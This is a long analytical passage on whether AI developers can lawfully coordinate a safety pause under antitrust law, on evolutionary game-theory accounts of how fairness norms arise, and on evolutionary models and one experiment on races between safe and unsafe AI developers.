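A joint pause carries the most risk under competition law. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developer has met agreed safety thresholds. In the voluntary version, each company decides for itself whether to stop, and the risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act is low. In the formal version, the companies promise each other to stop, and a court could treat the promise as a plain agreement to restrict output. In an intermediate version, the companies sign separate contracts with the same auditor,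 who orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output.

The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to attack in court. Developers need a clear trigger, a duty to notify, inspection, and a penalty for cheating, as did the cartel members Stigler described. A plaintiff's lawyer could present these features as the terms of an agreement and as proof that it exists.

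An unwritten agreement can still violate antitrust law. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each gone along with the same cinema operator's proposal, although nobody had proved that they dealt with one another directly. Companies may lawfully copy a rival's public decision, but if a developer publicly offers to pause on condition that the others do, a court could treat matching pauses as acceptance. Cooperative norms are awkward for antitrust law because each developer restrains itself in the expectation that the others will do the same.

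A safety justification might not save the pause even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this defence an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a monitored pause that addresses a catastrophic risk to people who never bought the product. A 1984 case about a college athletic association's limits on televised football also offers some support. The association lost, but the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on output, which are ordinarily illegal per se, because sports leagues can't exist without some agreement among rivals.

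A sensible way to tell a sincere pause from a cartel is to look at how the companies gain. Members of a cartel gain because their customers pay more or get less, while developers in a sincere pause gain, along with everyone else, because a disaster becomes less likely. But the same pause can bring both kinds of gain. If six developers stop releasing new models for half a year, they also save money and keep selling old models without fear of a better one, even if the danger was imaginary. A pause would be harder to abuse if it started only after a danger had been measured, ended when the companies had fixed it, and left prices and existing products alone. Someone outside the companies should decide when it starts and when it ends.

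European law is broader in one respect, because Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers concerted practices and decisions by industry associations as well as agreements. It could therefore apply directly to rules made by the planned standards authority. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that, in cases about pricing algorithms, the European Commission maintains it need not show a formal agreement if it can show a concerted practice or an exchange of information. Conditional pledges followed by private talks about timing would look risky under that approach. But the treaty allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers could make a safety argument more easily under these conditions than in the engineers' case, though they would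 have to prove all four.

### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in the same essay he proposed common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and called some of the necessary coordination "legally challenging". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

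Lehane and Amodei can both be right. Lehane was speaking about conversations on safety, which existing law probably allows. Amodei's plan also includes limits on speed, which the law may not allow. Those limits would need more than Amodei's wording suggests, because a waiver for conversations would not clearly protect an agreement to slow down. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

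Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He later said that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing. In August he had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their frequent releases as evidence that it was healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A pacing agreement would make those releases less frequent.

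Other officials were sceptical of an exemption but more open to cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Mondaq's lawyers caution that the 2014 statement on cybersecurity does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases, and they advise companies to keep making decisions independently. A company that follows this advice can share findings and tests, but it can't bind itself to a joint pause.

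The Justice Department can review a specific proposal in advance and state in a letter whether it intends to sue. The letter would reassure companies, but state attorneys general could still bring their own cases, and private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages. A lawsuit filed in the third quarter of 2026 already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

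Only Congress can remove most of this risk. It could amend the joint research statute to allow temporary limits on output in response to a demonstrated danger, or it could require developers to stop at defined thresholds, so that they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers the second option the cleanest but the least likely in the near term. Companies would not need a pacing agreement, and the requirement would meet part of Ferguson's objection because they would be regulated without receiving an exemption.

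### Whether joint standards protect incumbents

The accusation that safety rules protect the leading companies is older than the request for a waiver. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders sincerely believed their warnings about the dangers. After Amodei's September essay, China's *Global Times* made a similar charge at the national level, calling his plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This accusation has some basis in Amodei's proposal, which combines pacing with strict controls on chip exports to China.

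A rule can keep competitors out even if the people who wrote it sincerely didn't intend that. The effect depends on the kind of rule. Audits and evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 percent of it, and one with revenue of $200 million spends 10 percent. Rules about open models could be even harsher. A duty to shut down a dangerous system might rule out open release altogether, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

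A limit on speed can shrink the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and a rule holds it at its present level for four months while a smaller rival keeps working at its usual pace. The lead shrinks to two months. A cap on capability therefore hurts the leader most, unless it also prevents followers from catching up. An agreement that froze everyone's relative position would protect incumbents much better, and regulators have good reason to watch for one.

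Who writes the rules also matters. Aidan Gomez, the co-founder of Cohere, wrote in September that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not set the rules for AI. Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris call, which commits it to common technical standards. Six governments and nine other companies also signed, and nobody had asked for an antitrust waiver.

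## Fairness norms and how evolution could produce them

An agreement that would leave every developer better off can still fail because the developers can't agree on who should gain most. Suppose a leader and a follower would get 6 and 2 without an agreement, but a total of 12 with one. At least three ways of sharing that total sound fair.

| Rule | Leader gets | Follower gets | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
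|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Equal gains | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shares in proportion to the fallbacks | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A fairness norm is a shared rule for dividing the gains and burdens of cooperation. For example, a leading developer and a follower might consider equal shares, proportional shares or equal gains. Equal shares would leave the leader no better off, so it would have no reason to sign. Both developers would gain under the other two rules, but the leader would prefer proportional shares and the follower would prefer equal gains.

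Dividing burdens raises the same difficulty. If both developers pause for the same length of time, the leader keeps its head start. A common capability threshold can shrink that lead, and a duty to wait for the follower removes it. The leader can call the equal pause fair, and the follower can call the threshold fair, because each rule sets the same requirement for both.

Self-interest alone doesn't settle such disputes, because the folk theorem allows many divisions to be stable in a long rivalry. Yet *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) points out that people who bargain over money in the laboratory split it equally when nothing distinguishes them. Evolutionary theories of fairness try to explain where such a norm comes from without assuming that anyone designed it.

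### Dividing a cake

Much of this work starts from a game devised by the mathematician John Nash. Two people each demand a share of a cake without consulting each other. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. If one person demands 90 percent and the other 10, neither can gain by changing her demand alone, so this is an equilibrium. Every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole cake is also an equilibrium.

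In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms analyses a version in which members of a very large population meet at random and each member always makes the same demand. Modest players ask for 1/3 of the cake, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3. Types that get more cake than average become more common, either because they leave more offspring or because others imitate them.

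Skyrms represents this process with the replicator equation. A type's share of the population changes at a rate equal to that share multiplied by the difference between the type's payoff and the population's average payoff:

*dxᵢ/dt* = *xᵢ*(*Uᵢ* − *Ū*)

Here *xᵢ* is type *i*'s share of the population, *Uᵢ* is its average payoff, and *Ū* is the population's average payoff. Modest players always get 1/3, because their demand is compatible with any other player's. Greedy players get 2/3 when they meet a modest player and nothing otherwise, so they average (2/3)*m*, where *m* is the modest share of the population. Fair players get 1/2 unless they meet a greedy player, so they average (1/2)(1 − *g*), where *g* is the greedy share.

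If everyone is fair, everyone gets 1/2 of the cake. A modest newcomer would get 1/3 and a greedy one nothing, so neither type can spread and equal division is stable. But a population that is half modest and half greedy is also stable. Both types average 1/3, while a fair newcomer would get 1/2 in half of her meetings and nothing in the rest, for an average of 1/4. This mixture wastes a third of the cake, because two greedy players get nothing when they meet and two modest players leave a third uneaten. Everyone would do better in a fair population, but a few people can't create one by changing their own demands.

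A population's starting point determines which of these states it reaches. Skyrms proves that a population with more than 70 percent fair players always moves to equal division. The proof doesn't depend on the exact form of the replicator equation, only on the most successful type always growing. For other starting points, Alexander and Skyrms simulated players dividing ten dimes, using 100,000 randomly chosen starting populations.

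| Where the population ended | Number of starting populations |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

With the money divided more coarsely or finely, between 57 and 63 percent of starting populations reached equal division. These figures assume that every starting population is equally likely, although nobody knows how early humans' demands were distributed. Even if that is right, more than a third of populations end up in an unequal and wasteful state.

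In this model, people inherit or copy only the size of a demand and are otherwise identical, so the model makes no prediction about unequal bargaining power. It also doesn't specify what counts as the cake. Demanding half gives the two developers 6 each if they treat the whole 12 as the cake, but 8 and 4 if they treat only the extra 4 as the cake.

### When like meets like

Equal division does much better if players meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Suppose a type makes up a share *x* of the population, and each member meets another of its type with probability *x* + *e*(1 − *x*) instead of *x*. Skyrms shows that when *e* is 1/5, every population that contains any fair players ends up dividing equally.

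Greedy players now lose by meeting each other more often, while fair players gain from meeting each other. Without fair players, the population would settle at 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy, with both types averaging 1/3 as before. But a few fair newcomers would average 0.35 and spread. By the same calculation, the mixture stops being stable once *e* exceeds 1/6.

In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) ask why players would tend to meet others who use the same strategy. Kinship might explain it, since relatives could share a genetic tendency and live close together, but Skyrms meant his model to cover learning and cultural change too. People who can work out what to demand can presumably also work out whom to deal with. Fair players gain by finding each other, greedy players gain by avoiding each other, and modest players have no reason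 to care whom they meet.

In the simulations, when only the fair players sought out their own type, some populations again ended in the unequal mixture. When greedy players also avoided each other just as strongly, the set of starting populations that led to the mixture grew by about 67 percent. It grew by roughly another 13 percent when being choosy lowered players' payoffs.

D'Arms and colleagues also doubt that our ancestors often played anything like this game. Real disputes over food have no referee who confiscates it when the demands are too high. The food might still spoil while people argue, or a fight might do more harm than the food is worth. But such disputes usually arise between people who know each other and can choose their partners, which brings back the problem of greedy players who look for modest ones.

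Skyrms replied that he had claimed to offer only the beginning of an explanation. He proved that small changes to the equations don't disturb the result with *e* at 1/5, but accepted that larger changes in who meets whom can reverse it. He also accepted that a complete explanation would need independent evidence that players of the same type met often enough. He suspected that stronger sorting by both fair and greedy players would make the unequal mixture unstable again. In simulations by D'Arms and colleagues, however, stronger sorting by both types had led more populations to the mixture.

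In *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice*, the philosopher Jason Alexander answered the criticism with a model in which players' locations determine whom they meet. In the version he published with Skyrms, 10,000 players occupy a square grid and each divides ten dimes with each of eight neighbours. Players then copy their most successful neighbour if that neighbour did better than them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of runs, after about 16 rounds on average. It took over in only about 68 percent when Alexander and Skyrms gave every player eight new random neighbours each round instead of fixed ones.

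A patch of fair players grows at its edge. Fair players just inside the edge split equally with all eight neighbours and earn 40 dimes. A player just outside a straight edge who demands six dimes gets nothing from his three fair neighbours and at most 30 from the other five, while the fair players next to him earn 35. He therefore has a reason to copy them, and they have no reason to switch to his demand.

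Fixed neighbourhoods produce the sorting that Skyrms had assumed, but only because nobody on the grid can move. A greedy player has to deal with its neighbours and can't go looking for modest players. The objection remains serious for societies whose members choose their own partners.

### Young's bargaining conventions

The economist Peyton Young showed how equal division could emerge without assuming that people tend to meet others like themselves. In his models, people usually respond sensibly to what others have demanded, but occasionally someone makes a random demand, as an experiment or by mistake. Enough random demands at once can push a population from one stable state into another. Because it takes more of them to leave equal division than to enter it, the share of time the population spends at equal division approaches 100 percent as random demands become rarer. Young calls such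 a state stochastically stable.

The main criticism of Young's explanation is that the process could take far too long. Suppose that two thirds of 10,000 people demand four dimes out of ten and one third demand six, so that both groups average four. Demanding five pays better only if fewer than 2,000 people demand six, so about 1,334 of the 3,333 who demand six would have to try five in the same round. If each did so with a probability of 1 percent, only about 33 would try it in a typical round. Alexander and Skyrms accept Young's mathematics but object that his explanation may need an almost unlimited amount of time. On their grid, a very small cluster of people who demand five is enough for that demand to spread.

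In a model Young published in 1993, members of two classes, such as landlords and tenants, bargain over a fixed sum. Each person knows some of the past bargains between the classes and makes the demand that would get them the most if the other side kept behaving the same way. A division can become customary without anyone proposing it, and people then demand their usual share because they expect the others to demand theirs.

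Young's model does predict how unequal power affects the division. If people within each class have the same preferences and everyone knows equally many precedents, the classes will usually be close to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The two developers would get 8 and 4, because gains of 2 each have a larger product than any other split of the extra 4. A class gets less if its members know fewer precedents or are more afraid of ending up with nothing. If members of the two classes sometimes swap places, only the equal split is stable in the long run.

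### Binmore's original position

Young's convention forms over many bargains, but people often need to agree at once. The economist Ken Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, argues that fairness evolved to help them do so. Early humans dealt with each other repeatedly, with no outside authority to enforce their agreements. Many ways of cooperating would have been stable among them, so they needed a method for choosing one that everyone could anticipate.

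Binmore thinks this method resembles the original position, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Since they might end up among the worst off, they pay close attention to that group. Rawls held that people have a natural duty to comply with the just institutions that result. Binmore assumes instead that people will cheat whenever they can gain by it, so both the agreement and the procedure for reaching it have to be self-enforcing.

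People at a dinner table skip this negotiation. Ślepowroński (2025) explains in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* that people go straight to the agreement they would have reached that way, because they don't have time to bargain over everything.

Binmore argues that without an outside enforcer, the procedure leads to an agreement in which

(*x*₁ − *s*₁)/*w*₁ = (*x*₂ − *s*₂)/*w*₂

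where *x* is what each person gets, *s* is what each would get without an agreement, and *w* is a weight that reflects how deserving others consider that person. For the two developers, equal weights produce 8 and 4. If the leader's weight is three times the follower's, the result is 9 and 3. The choice between equal gains and proportional shares thus becomes a disagreement about weights. With an outside enforcer, people behind the veil would choose the largest weighted total instead, but Binmore doubts that our ancestors had one when a sense of fairness first evolved.

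On this account, humans inherit the procedure through their genes and learn the weights from their culture, much as they inherit a capacity for language but learn French or Japanese. Binmore's *Bargaining and fairness* traces the procedure to food-sharing, which insures animals against hunger. It would have begun within families, where kinship provides the weights. A full cousin has a one in eight chance of sharing a given gene, so should count for one eighth as much as oneself. People could later extend the procedure to strangers by treating them as relatives, but only custom could determine how close a relative a stranger counted as.

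Binmore's main evidence comes from societies that lived entirely by hunting and gathering into the twentieth century. From the Kalahari to Greenland, they had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007), he notes that people in such societies hoard food secretly when they think they can get away with it, and that they usually share because the others would punish them if they didn't. Similar customs in such distant places are consistent with an inherited procedure. But in all these societies every hunter sometimes came home with nothing, so each society could have discovered the benefits of sharing independently.

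The weights reflect unequal bargaining power. Binmore expects them to change over time until the fair agreement matches the Nash bargaining solution. In one of his examples, which Ślepowroński reproduces, Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places but value the places differently. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows the three places that matter.

| Place | Adam gets | Eve gets | Why people might choose it |
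|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | Both gain 24 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | Nash bargaining solution: gains of 30 and 20 have the largest product |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | Largest total, 58 |

With equal weights, Adam and Eve would consider place 6 fair, although hard bargaining would lead them to place 7. Binmore's theory implies that Eve's weight will drift down to two thirds of Adam's, after which both will think place 7 is fair. In the long run, fairness gives the stronger party what it could have got by bargaining. Binmore accepts this and says fairness can balance power but can't replace it. Fairness is still useful because it lets people agree quickly when a new opportunity arises.

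In *The evolution of fairness norms* (2006), the economist Paul Seabright sympathizes with Binmore's approach but sees a dilemma in it. Binmore's early humans care only about themselves and their relatives, so they cooperate with others only because someone is watching them. If they watched each other closely enough to sustain cooperation, they could also have bargained directly, and anyone who bargained hard would have done better than someone with a sense of fairness. If they watched each other less, a sense of fairness might have been useful when they couldn't bargain, but selfish people would have cheated too often for much cooperation to survive.

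Seabright considers the second situation more realistic, because a forager who found honey alone could eat some and hide the rest. He solves the problem by dropping the assumption that everyone is selfish. If some people return kindness and avenge cheating even at their own expense, others have a reason to build a reputation for doing the same. A small number of sincere reciprocators can therefore support a lot of cooperation.

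Binmore could partly defend his account by pointing to lack of time. A group can meet occasionally to agree on its main rules, as Seabright suggests, but not to decide who goes through a door first, so its members need some shortcut for small matters. However, a simple custom such as giving way to the elder would also work, so the need for speed doesn't explain why evolution would have produced something as elaborate as the original position.

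Binmore thinks our sense of fairness works best in small matters, since it did not evolve to solve the problems of a nation state. Ślepowroński objects that Binmore still wants to use it for public policy, without comparing it with other ways of solving coordination problems.

### Choosing partners

Binmore's explanation assumes that people expect to keep dealing with each other. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, instead assume that people can leave. They distinguish partner control, in which someone responds to a cheat by cheating in return, from partner choice, in which she switches to a better partner.

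One example from nature is a small cleaner fish that eats parasites off larger fish, its clients. It can cheat by eating a client's mucus instead, and the client then swims away to another cleaner. The client is only looking for better service, but the cheat still loses business. In experiments, cleaners also behaved better when another potential client was nearby.

According to Baumard and colleagues, humans likewise competed to be chosen as partners. Others passed over people who offered too little and exploited those who offered too much. Selection therefore favoured people who shared the costs and benefits of cooperation impartially. On this account, people inherit a sense of fairness that guides their judgement in many situations and is much more than a fixed demand.

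Partner choice also narrows the range of stable divisions that the folk theorem leaves open. Suppose any two members of a group can produce 12 together, all are equally able, and partners are easy to find. A person who offers 4 and keeps 8 will lose her partner to someone who offers 5 and keeps 7. That person will lose out to someone who offers 6. Nobody gains by offering more than 6, since she could keep 6 for herself with another partner.

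This reasoning also suggests why greedy players did well in the simulations by D'Arms and colleagues. A modest player in the cake model always demands 1/3, so he gains nothing by leaving a greedy partner for a fair one. If he could raise his demand when he found a fair partner, greedy players would have trouble keeping modest partners.

Baumard and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that people choose partners in this way. Among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, people in a dispute can easily move to another camp. Among the Chenchu of India, a man could join two or three other groups, but if he was known to be selfish, none might keep him for long. In an experiment with 122 secondary school students, participants guessed better than chance how generously their classmates had divided money, and the more generous students tended to be friends with each other. The historical evidence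 is less reliable because it includes Greif's disputed work on medieval traders.

Someone with better alternatives should get more. If the leader in the opening example could get 8 by working with another company, the follower would have to offer at least 8. Baumard and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why people in economic games give larger shares to those who contributed more effort or talent.

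But people often condemn those who use their bargaining power to the full, such as a shopkeeper who doubles the price of water after an earthquake. In a reply to critics, Baumard and his co-authors denied that fairness merely translates bargaining power into morals. They argued that long-term alternatives shaped our sense of fairness, and that temporary swings in supply and demand tend to even out. Their theory can explain why the shopkeeper's price seems unfair, since his advantage is temporary, but it has more trouble explaining objections to an advantage that lasts for generations.

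In *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2013) points out that equality has followed a U-shaped path, from small foraging societies through much less equal ones to large modern democracies. He accepts that partner choice explains the foraging societies and modern democracies well but argues that it can't explain the unequal societies in between. He prefers a theory based on bargaining power, in which equal sharing is the special case where nobody has much more power than anyone else.

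Defenders of partner choice could answer that it had little effect on how people shared in the middle period because many people were unable to leave. Seabright notes, in discussing Binmore's theory, that many of those societies depended on slaves, who could not walk away from the social contract. This answer explains why the weak had to accept unequal treatment, but not why those societies, by Seabright's account, overwhelmingly held theories of justice that approved of inequality. Such theories are hard to reconcile with an inherited disposition to share impartially, unless culture can override that disposition.

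## Evolutionary models of the AI race

Researchers have also used evolutionary game theory to study whether careful development would spread among AI companies that copy their more successful rivals. Han, Pereira and colleagues began this line of work in *To regulate or not* (2019), where they asked when a regulator would have to enforce safety and when it should leave developers alone.

### One race between two developers

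In each round of the race, two developers share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays 1 for its precautions, while an unsafe one moves at speed 1.5 and pays nothing. Two safe developers get 2 each and keep 1 after paying for precautions. If only one is safe, it gets 4 × 1/2.5 = 1.6 and keeps 0.6, while its rival gets 2.4. Two unsafe developers get 2 each and keep all of it.

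The first developer to finish also wins a prize, which the two share if they tie. In the main example the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps, so a developer that never takes precautions finishes in about 67 rounds. But it runs a fixed risk of losing everything it has earned, and one that skips precautions half the time runs half that risk. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Developer's conduct | Rival's conduct | Market only | With the prize | With the prize and a 60% risk |
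|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 152.4 | 61.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 77 | 30.8 |

At a 60 percent risk this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers end up with 30.8 instead of 51.

The 100 developers in the model choose strategies mostly by imitation, not by reasoning about this table. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βd*)), where *d* is how much more the other earns and *β* is the strength of selection. When *β* is 0.1, a developer that compares itself with one earning 10 more has a 73 percent chance of copying it. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

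### Where safety spreads and where it is excessive

If the prize is much larger than the market, the outcome depends mainly on the unsafe developer's speed, *s*, and its risk of disaster, *p*. Two unsafe developers share the prize as two safe ones do, but get it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore earn more when all of them are safe if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

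Safe development spreads only at a higher risk than that. In an evenly divided population, a safe developer wins half the prize against other safe developers and nothing against unsafe ones. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against safe developers and half against unsafe ones, so it wins three times as much overall, and it also finishes faster. Safe development therefore spreads more easily than unsafe development only when the risk *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, this threshold is 78 percent, compared with 33 percent for the earlier one.

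| Risk of disaster | Developers earn more if all are | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe development |

Han and colleagues call the middle range of risk the dilemma zone, and they think a short race needs regulation only there. The zone widens with more competitors, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones to the prize. With five developers, safe development spreads only when the risk is above 94 percent.

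Retaliation does not help in a short race. If a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, an unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and takes the whole prize.

Below 33 percent, compulsory precautions would lower developers' average earnings, so they would be excessive if only those earnings counted. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one developer's disaster hurts its safe rival. They found little difference in short races, because the safe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. Even in that version, two unsafe developers each face only their own risk. If either one's disaster ruined both, safety would become better for the pair at about 18 percent instead of 33. Counting harm to the public would lower the threshold further.

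In a very long race, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's payoff, so the outcome depends on the market payoffs. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each, before accounting for risk, while two safe ones earn 1 each, so safety is better for the pair only when the risk is above 50 percent. However, the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival can spread once the risk reaches 25 percent. When the risk is between 25 and 50 percent, Han and colleagues would therefore encourage developers to take more risks.

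This result depends on a questionable detail of the formula, which leaves out the risk to a developer that skips precautions in retaliation. If that developer ran the same risk as its rival, the strategy would spread only when the risk was above 50 percent, and the excess would disappear. Strict monitoring could bring the excess back. If unsafe developers were caught half the time and lost that round's earnings, safe development would spread at any level of risk, even though developers would earn more without it when the risk was below 33 percent.

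### Slowing down a rival

Speed decides a short race, so the sanctions in later versions of the model slow unsafe developers down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added safe developers that lose some of their own speed to slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it.

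Suppose a punisher can give up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from its rival. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Safety then spreads in the dilemma zone, but also where the risk is low. At a 10 percent risk, two unsafe developers would earn about 69 each and two safe ones only 51. Punishers still take over because they beat any unsafe developer they meet, an outcome Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

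Punishment can also work when it sets the punisher back heavily. If a punisher can stop its rival completely by halting its own development as well, neither wins the prize, and punishers do better than unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone. But the gain may not last because, as with other kinds of peer punishment, willing punishers can gradually disappear while everyone is safe, and unsafe development then returns.

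In the same study, a developer could reward a safe rival by giving up some speed to help it go faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewards avoided over-regulation because they never made safety spread where the risk was low. In the dilemma zone, however, they usually worked less well than punishment. Safe developers that accept help without giving any always do better than those that give it, so rewarders remain rare and mainly help other safe developers to spread.

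### Punishing only broken pledges

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing unsafe development only where the risk is high, but it may not know the risk of a new technology until companies have built it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to be subject to punishment. Before a race, each of two developers says whether it will pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished by being slowed down. If one refuses, the willing developer also skips precautions.

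A developer that refuses therefore can't take advantage of a careful rival. If its rival is willing to pledge, its choice decides whether both are safe or both are unsafe. At a 60 percent risk, pledging has a payoff of 51 and refusing 30.8. At 10 percent, the payoff from pledging is still 51, but refusing yields about 69. Without a regulator having to estimate the risk, developers come to pledge where safety benefits them as a group and refuse where it doesn't, an option that blanket punishment removes.

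In the simulations, openly unsafe developers dominated at low risk. Developers that pledged and punished cheats dominated in the first part of the dilemma zone, and developers that were safe without pledging dominated at higher risks. The results were similar when an outside institution punished the cheats instead.

The punishment must be strong enough to deter false pledges. If a punisher must give up 1 unit of speed to take 1 from a cheat, it stops while the cheat continues at 0.5. The cheat still wins, although it needs about 198 rounds instead of 67, and some false pledgers survive in the population. An institution avoids this problem, but the model assumes it is free to run. When Han and colleagues halved the institution's penalty, unsafe development fell less in the dilemma zone.

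Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, adds two conditions from related models of cooperation. The payoff given up to arrange a pledge must be small compared with the benefit of cooperation, and the compensation for breaking the pledge must be high enough to drive out insincere signers.

Few real sanctions, except perhaps the loss of computing capacity, could slow a frontier developer by two thirds. The model also assumes the other side always notices a broken pledge.

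Letting developers refuse to pledge is harmless only if they bear the whole risk themselves. If most of the damage would fall on the public, they would refuse at levels of risk where everyone else wanted them to be careful. Their refusal would also free their rivals to stop holding back, much as Anthropic's conditional promise of June 2026 lets it continue if others do not slow down.

These race models represent customers only as a market of fixed size. Han describes a separate model in which users deal repeatedly with an AI system, and checking whether it has served them well takes effort. Users who check only occasionally after a run of good behaviour outcompete those who check every time. Checking less saves effort, but it would also give a developer more time to lower its standards unnoticed.

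### Unequal developers

In the original model any developer can meet any other, but real companies differ in how many rivals they face. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed developers on networks where each races against its neighbours and copies from them. A square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, made almost no difference. Networks with a few highly connected hubs made unsafe development much rarer in the dilemma zone.

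Hubs matter because a developer's payoff is the total from all its races. A safe hub with safe neighbours earns far more than they do, so they keep copying it. An unsafe hub turns its neighbours unsafe, which reduces the hub's earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the advantage almost vanished.

In short races, making some developers permanently safe, starting with the most connected, greatly reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone and had a smaller effect where the risk was low. In long races, one permanently safe hub in a population of a thousand was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where developers would have earned more without precautions.

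This is encouraging for a regulator that can reach only a few important companies, but it may not apply to frontier AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete directly with one another, so they resemble the fully connected population, which has no hubs, more than a network in which one company races against hundreds of small ones.

### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short version of the game. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. The round payoffs and speeds matched the original model. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every round.

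The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk.

From the second round on, players in the 10 percent group made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than players in the other groups, who each averaged 56 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would help explain their behaviour. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group later.

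The researchers then looked for other patterns. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. When both players had just been safe, players who were behind also tended to be less careful than players who were ahead. The evidence for this second pattern, which gave the paper its title, is weak. The pattern was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, neither pattern quite reached significance.

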